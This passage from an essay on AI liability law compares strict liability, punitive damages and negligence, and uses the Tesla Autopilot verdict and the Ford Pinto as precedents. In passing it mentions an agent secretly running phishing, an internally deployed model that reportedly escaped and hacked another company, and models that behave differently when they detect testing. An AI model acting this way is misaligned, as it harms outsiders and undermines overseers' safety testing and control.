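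Weil helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which is narrower than his full proposal. The bill would make a developer liable for an AI agent's conduct if that conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. For example, the developer could be liable if a user told an agent to start a profitable internet business and it secretly sent phishing emails and stole people's identities. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause a catastrophe. According to Weil, a company may be unable to pay for harm on that scale.

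*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a different approach, based on nuclear power. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, but the law would cap what they owed so that insurers could cover it. The paper argues that a cap need not make companies much more careless, since a company can't pay more than it has anyway. Weil rejects the nuclear model. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can enforce safety while the law limits liability. With frontier AI, he thinks, safety has to depend more on the threat of paying for the worst outcomes.

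### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models. He argues that an AI company captures only part of the benefit its models create, so if it must pay for all the harm, it will hold back products that would do more good than harm.

Suppose a developer is deciding how freely a model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

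Weil replies that governments should reward public benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, not by letting companies impose risks on others. He adds that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still want to build it after paying for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised company would gain by refusing to answer the question about doses. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and legislatures are unlikely to write one.

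Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for everyday advice. But Weil's rule covers harm that comes from the inherently dangerous nature of advanced AI, so it might not apply to a question about doses. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but it is harder to classify one that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could do so only by weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does. Defenders can also use a model that finds software flaws, so releasing it may prevent more attacks than it enables.

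The economist Joshua Gans has modelled this problem, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In his model, AI providers sell the same service to attackers, defenders and productive users. Liability can price out some productive users, and compensating targets weakens their defences. With access to cybersecurity tools held fixed, he finds that a monopoly provider of a worthwhile service should sometimes bear part of the cost of attacks, but never all of it.

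### Companies that would go bankrupt anyway

Ramakrishnan agrees that the worst harms would bankrupt a developer, but he sees this as a reason to prefer negligence. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release makes the company more likely to convince a jury that it took reasonable care, and therefore more likely to survive.

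Strict liability can fail to give a company enough incentive even when the potential damage is far less than trillions of dollars. In another of Weil's examples, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage. It can spend $10 million on safeguards that reduce the risk to 1 percent, or $50 million on safeguards that reduce it to 0.5 percent. The better safeguards would cost $40 million more and prevent $1 billion in expected damage to the public. But the company can lose only its $5 billion, so they would reduce its own expected losses by just $25 million. Under strict liability, it would therefore be better off financially with the cheaper safeguards.

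Weil accepts the premise, which is why he adds punitive damages. In the trillion-dollar example, the expected damage is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, so after a near miss a jury could award five times as much for the riskier one. Ramakrishnan's objection therefore holds against strict liability alone, but not against Weil's full proposal, provided that near misses happen and the company can pay the damages. Compulsory insurance would help less. An insurer whose policy was capped below $1 trillion would lose the same amount in either disaster, so it would have no reason to charge more for the riskier release.

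### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law need not ignore the choice to release a dangerous model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Society accepts the kind of risk involved in a driver's choice of route, so courts don't question that choice. He sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that might do serious harm in unpredictable ways. He thinks a developer that told a jury it could not have prevented its model's behaviour would invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In the *Raine* case, for example, OpenAI answers that it tested its model thoroughly.

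This is a good reply to the claim that negligence doesn't cover the decision to release a product, but a drug too harmful for anyone is an extreme case. Suppose a model does a great deal of good and its developer was careful, but it still injures a few people in a way nobody foresaw. A jury could reasonably find that releasing it was justified, and those people would get nothing. Under Weil's rule, the company would pay them if their injuries came from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous.

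The two are closer on systems that plainly misbehave. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from that alone, or even require the developer to prove that it was careful. He thinks courts could also relax the requirement to prove causation, as they have in other cases where strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. The Rhode Island bill would make a developer pay for much the same kind of behaviour. The main difference is that under Ramakrishnan's rule the developer could still win by showing it had taken reasonable care.

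### Reasons not to look for danger

A company that tests its model for dangers may produce evidence that later helps someone sue it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence and strict liability both discourage testing, but strict liability probably does so more. A record of careful testing can at least help the company defend itself under negligence, while under strict liability it only helps the plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm.

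The problem also affects how companies release their models. If a company runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims may never find out which model the hacker used. Strict liability could therefore push a company to publish its model, which is riskier, whereas under negligence a jury might count that choice against the company.

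Weil's case for strict liability offers a partial answer, because a company that must pay for harm however careful it was has a reason to look for new ways to prevent it, beyond the established practices that negligence requires. An insurer could also demand test results before issuing a policy. Neither helps much when the company can't fix a danger and outsiders are unlikely to trace it to the company. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly, whichever liability rule applies.

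### What Weil concedes

Weil's proposal for punitive damages works only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe. He calculates that if there are 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, each smaller accident would have to cost the company $1 billion. With only ten smaller accidents, each would have to cost $100 billion, and the threat would probably fail to deter the company. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might cause no smaller accidents first.

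Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in an online comment. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, which is another difficult thing for juries to estimate.

Liability can't address some harms for other reasons. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a competitor then rushes out a dangerous system, nobody could plausibly sue the first company. Developers might move abroad, where American judgments are hard to enforce, and governments that build their own AI have little to fear from lawsuits. Weil would use other policies for these problems, including subsidies for safety research and treaties to enforce foreign judgments. If warning shots are rare, he would consider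 requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for drugs.

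## Do AI harms resemble vehicle defects, and did liability make cars safer?

Weil would make developers liable whether or not their systems were defective. In car liability cases, the injured person has to show a defect, and it isn't obvious that a trained model has a design that could be defective.

### Does a trained model have a design?

Some parts of an AI system plainly resemble a vehicle's design. Developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. If the prompt puts great weight on pleasing the user, and the model then encourages a psychotic delusion, a plaintiff can challenge that instruction much as Erling Larsen challenged the Corvair's steering shaft. Ramakrishnan accepts this but argues that the comparison fails for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers don't pick those numbers.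 An automated search sets them by trial and error during training, and developers learn what it has produced by testing the result.

Under California's standard jury instruction on the risk-utility test, jurors compare the product with a safer design. Under the state's negligence instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Suppose a developer wrote a faultless system prompt but tested the model too little, and so missed its tendency to encourage self-harm. The complaint is really about the testing, and Ramakrishnan thinks that jurors told to consider an "alternative design" will either be confused or consider the testing only indirectly. Monitoring raises the same difficulty. If employees who are supposed to review suspicious activity overlook a hacker, there may be nothing wrong with the model.

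Plaintiffs in many states can add a negligence claim to a design-defect claim, but jurors decide both on the same evidence, and courts might not let them reach different answers. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing the Chevrolet Blazer if the design was not defective.

Sharkey replies that developers make many choices a plaintiff could cite in a product liability claim, including how they clean the training data, set the parameters that govern training and test the model. Ramakrishnan concedes this but thinks a focus on the finished product will still distort judgments about how much those choices matter.

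The plaintiff's best evidence that a safer design was feasible may be another model, such as the developer's previous version or a competitor's, that is just as useful but doesn't encourage delusions. With that evidence, nobody has to explain the weights. This approach won't work when every model has the same flaw, and it doesn't help with failures of monitoring, where Ramakrishnan's objection is hardest to answer.

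Manufacturing defects may have the opposite problem of being too easy to prove, because any departure from the intended design counts. An airbag is meant to inflate when its sensors register a certain force. If it does and the passenger is still hurt, it worked as intended. AI developers often define a safeguard by its outcome, such as never helping anyone build a bomb, so every failure is a departure from what they intended. Read literally, the rule would make the developer strictly liable for every failure, while a company that never set that goal would not have departed from its design.

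Courts could avoid this by applying the consumer expectations test instead, since few properly warned users expect a filter to catch everything. But bystanders have not read the warning and may have no expectations of the system.

Courts could also judge a system by its overall record. Ramakrishnan notes that in negligence cases about car design, courts already look at the fatality rate of the whole product line, and he sees no reason to treat self-driving cars differently. A system that crashed half as often as human drivers might then pass even though it sometimes killed people. This is easier for cars, which make millions of comparable trips, than for chatbots.

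### Inattentive drivers and deliberate misuse

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest any case has come to testing the car precedent on an automated system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

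In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault on McGee and one-third on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury divided the loss much as in the earlier steering-column example, but here the plaintiffs blamed the product for the crash itself, so nobody had to work out how much injury the product had added.

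In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla in a fatal Autopilot crash case, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had argued that carmakers should not be held responsible for reckless drivers. It had also tried to reduce the punitive damages to roughly $23 million under a Florida cap, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

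Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July 2026 the business lobby filed a brief arguing that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the punitive award, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March.

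If the verdict survives, it will support holding developers liable for foreseeable inattention by users. A car that does most of the steering gives its driver a reason to stop watching the road. The company can check where the driver is looking or limit the roads on which the system works. Either is probably easier than teaching millions of drivers never to be distracted.

Deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model is a harder case. McGee did not want to crash, so a design that kept his eyes on the road would have helped him too. A hacker wants to do harm, will work to defeat the safeguards, and relies on abilities that honest users also want. General Motors could move a steering shaft without taking away anything drivers valued, but Ramakrishnan points out that training a downloadable model not to help anyone cause a pandemic would also make it less useful for legitimate biology.

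Product liability law developed to protect customers, and this can work against other victims. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than "would be expected by a farmer". The victims' own expectations did not count. On that reasoning, a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to show that the model was more dangerous than its ordinary users expected.

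The risk-utility test does not solve the problem either if no safer version of the model exists. Courts are generally unwilling to call such a product defective unless it has very little social value, which would be hard to argue about a model that millions of people use at work.

### Harms without a sale or distribution

Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products. A carmaker can't do much harm with a design it keeps in a drawer, but an AI developer can do a great deal with a model it never releases. Ramakrishnan describes several ways this could happen:

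- An employee steals the weights of a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people.
- A foreign adversary intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory for classified testing.
- A developer lends a model to an outside tester without checking the tester properly, and someone there misuses it.
- A company uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent, and the model encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother.

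Ramakrishnan reports that an internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company on its own.

It is less clear whether product liability applies to models released for free. If a company publishes a model's weights to gain a commercial advantage, a court might treat that as commercial distribution. If the company has no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply.

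Negligence law can cover all these cases because it imposes a general duty not to create unreasonable risks. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. It would be natural to extend this duty to organisations holding model weights that could help someone kill on a similar scale.

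Judges could instead interpret "distribution" broadly enough to include free releases, but everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. A hobbyist who built a small free app on a defective model might then be liable along with the company that trained it. Courts could make an exception for hobbyists, but that would make the rule less predictable. So even if AI is classified as a product, many cases would still depend on negligence law, including cases involving some of the most dangerous systems.

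### What the studies of car safety found

Supporters of AI liability often assume that lawsuits made cars safer. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that for widely sold products such as cars, the costs of liability to customers probably exceed its benefits. Customers avoid products with a bad reputation, and regulators set minimum standards, so carmakers would have strong reasons to make safe cars even if no customer could sue. Only what liability adds to these incentives should count as its effect on safety. Liability is also expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

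Their main evidence on cars is a 1991 study by John Graham, which tested whether liability reduced road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one thing varies with another while allowing for other influences. He found no benefit. More liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Graham's measure of liability was crude. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) points out that it was a count of reported crashworthiness cases from a legal database, and that it is unclear how the cases were chosen. Most claims settle and never appear in such a database. The study also looked only at deaths, so it could have missed a fall in injuries like Larsen's.

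Graham also examined five safety problems: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. He concluded that carmakers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputations. Liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases, although it probably made some of the improvements happen sooner. That could still matter a good deal, since people can die if the fix for a common car is delayed by a few years.

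Polinsky and Shavell also cite George Priest, who found that the surge in product liability litigation in the 1970s and 1980s had no visible effect on accident rates. But he used broad categories that included many accidents unrelated to defective products, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed in his figures.

Goldberg and Zipursky's most important objection is that these studies measure what happened when strict liability was added to negligence, whereas Polinsky and Shavell ask what would happen if customers could not sue at all. No study has tested that. The objection applies less fully to Graham, because *Larsen* itself was a negligence case and a count of crashworthiness suits probably includes both negligence and strict liability claims. Still, customers could already sue for negligence under *MacPherson* in the earliest years Graham studied, so he had no period without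 liability to compare.

They also cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies. The executives said that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, but that it often didn't make clear what to change. These interviews are direct evidence about how companies make decisions, though executives may misjudge their own motives.

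Liability can also reduce safety. Polinsky and Shavell mention a 2008 study of small aircraft, which found that strict liability increased the accident rate. Liability depressed sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* similarly warns that if courts treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones, they may discourage products that would be safer overall. A driving system that is safer than human drivers but fails in unfamiliar ways is an obvious candidate.

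### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto case is the usual example of a lawsuit changing a carmaker's behavior. *Driven to Safety*, an advocacy report on a law firm's website, gives the familiar account that Ford knew the fuel tank could explode in minor rear-end collisions and that a fix would cost as little as $11 a car, but calculated that it would be more profitable to let people burn. In 1978, a California jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

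The law professor Gary Schwartz re-examined the case in 1991 and found much of this version wrong. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, the notorious memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers of all American cars, not rear-end fires in Pintos or what lawsuits would cost Ford. Schwartz put the deaths in Pinto rear-end fires at 27, as WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* recounts, far below the hundreds some critics had alleged.

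Schwartz also calculated death rates from federal accident records and vehicle registrations, and compared them with figures that Ford had produced. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on the ethics of the case, reports his results:

| Measure | Pinto | Comparable small cars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in all crashes per million cars, 1975 | about 299 | 327 |
| Deaths in all crashes per million cars, 1976 | about 322 | 338 |
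| Fatal accidents with fire per million cars, per year | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Annual death rate in rear-end crashes with fire, 1975–80 | 2.74 | 2.24 |

Overall, the Pinto was slightly safer than the average small car, but its death rate in rear-end fires, the danger that made it famous, was about 22 percent higher. Schwartz was cautious about the fire comparison. The Volkswagen Beetle, for example, did not have its fuel tank in the back, which lowered the average for the other cars. But Ford had improved the Pinto's tank by 1977, so the figure may understate the danger of earlier Pintos.

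A court that judged cars only by their overall death rates would have cleared the Pinto, but the risk-utility test lets a jury examine the design of its fuel tank. *Barker* set out that test in California two weeks before *Grimshaw* went to the jury. The choice between the two approaches will matter for any AI system that is safer than a person on average but has one serious flaw that its developer could cheaply fix.

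The Pinto also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of lawsuits. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford gave information to the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, which petitioned federal regulators to investigate. The magazine *Mother Jones* used the same material in a 1977 exposé. Regulators opened an investigation that August, and a stricter fuel tank standard took effect for new cars the same year. The *Grimshaw* verdict followed in early 1978. That June, under pressure from regulators, Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles and fit them with a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield for the tank.

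Graham could reasonably conclude that publicity and regulators prompted the recall. But lawyers had supplied some of the information behind both, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that publicity, regulators and lawyers work together.

There is stronger evidence that federal standards made cars safer. Polinsky and Shavell cite one analysis of accidents from 1975 to 1978 that credited new car regulations with saving as many as 9,200 lives, and another that found a very large effect on occupants' death rates. Standards are also easier to study, since each applies to new cars from a known date, while liability spread gradually from state to state. Roads, seat-belt use and emergency care also changed over the same decades. Lawsuits probably sped up some improvements and exposed some dangers, but nobody has shown that they caused a large share of the fall in road deaths.

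Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right about cars, their argument only partly applies to AI. It depends on strong regulation, and Ramakrishnan calls the current regulation of AI development "anemic". It also concerns harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are in that position.

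### Insurance, standards and private certification

Some people instead conclude from cars that compensation should not depend on lawsuits at all. Around a dozen American states have no-fault car insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whoever caused the crash. Congress took a similar approach to vaccines in the 1980s, setting up a federal compensation scheme partly because manufacturers had limited room to make vaccines safer and lawsuits might have driven them out of the business.

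A fund like that for AI could pay injured people faster and spend less on lawyers. Someone would still have to decide disputes such as whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The fund would also weaken the incentive to prevent harm unless companies with worse records paid more into it. And claimants would have little reason to search a company's files, as the Pinto lawyers did, because they wouldn't have to prove what went wrong.

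The success of federal car standards suggests prioritizing safety rules set before release instead. Regulators could set such rules for cars because they could crash them into walls and measure the results. Some AI dangers can be tested in a similar way, such as whether a model will help an amateur make a known pathogen. But passing a test may prove little if the model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. A fixed standard could also be out of date within months.

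Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that private organisations should do this work instead. The government would authorise and oversee these organisations, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Private certifiers could update their rules faster than Congress or a federal agency, and developers would know in advance what they had to do, rather than learning it from a jury afterwards.

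Ball's plan does the opposite of what Congress did for cars in 1966, when it preserved lawsuits even against carmakers that met every federal standard. Under his plan, a certified developer could learn of a cheap way to prevent a common misuse, do nothing, and face no tort claim from the victims. It would be up to the certifier to notice and require the change. If developers can choose their certifier, each certifier also has a reason to be lenient, so the plan would depend heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw approval from lax certifiers.
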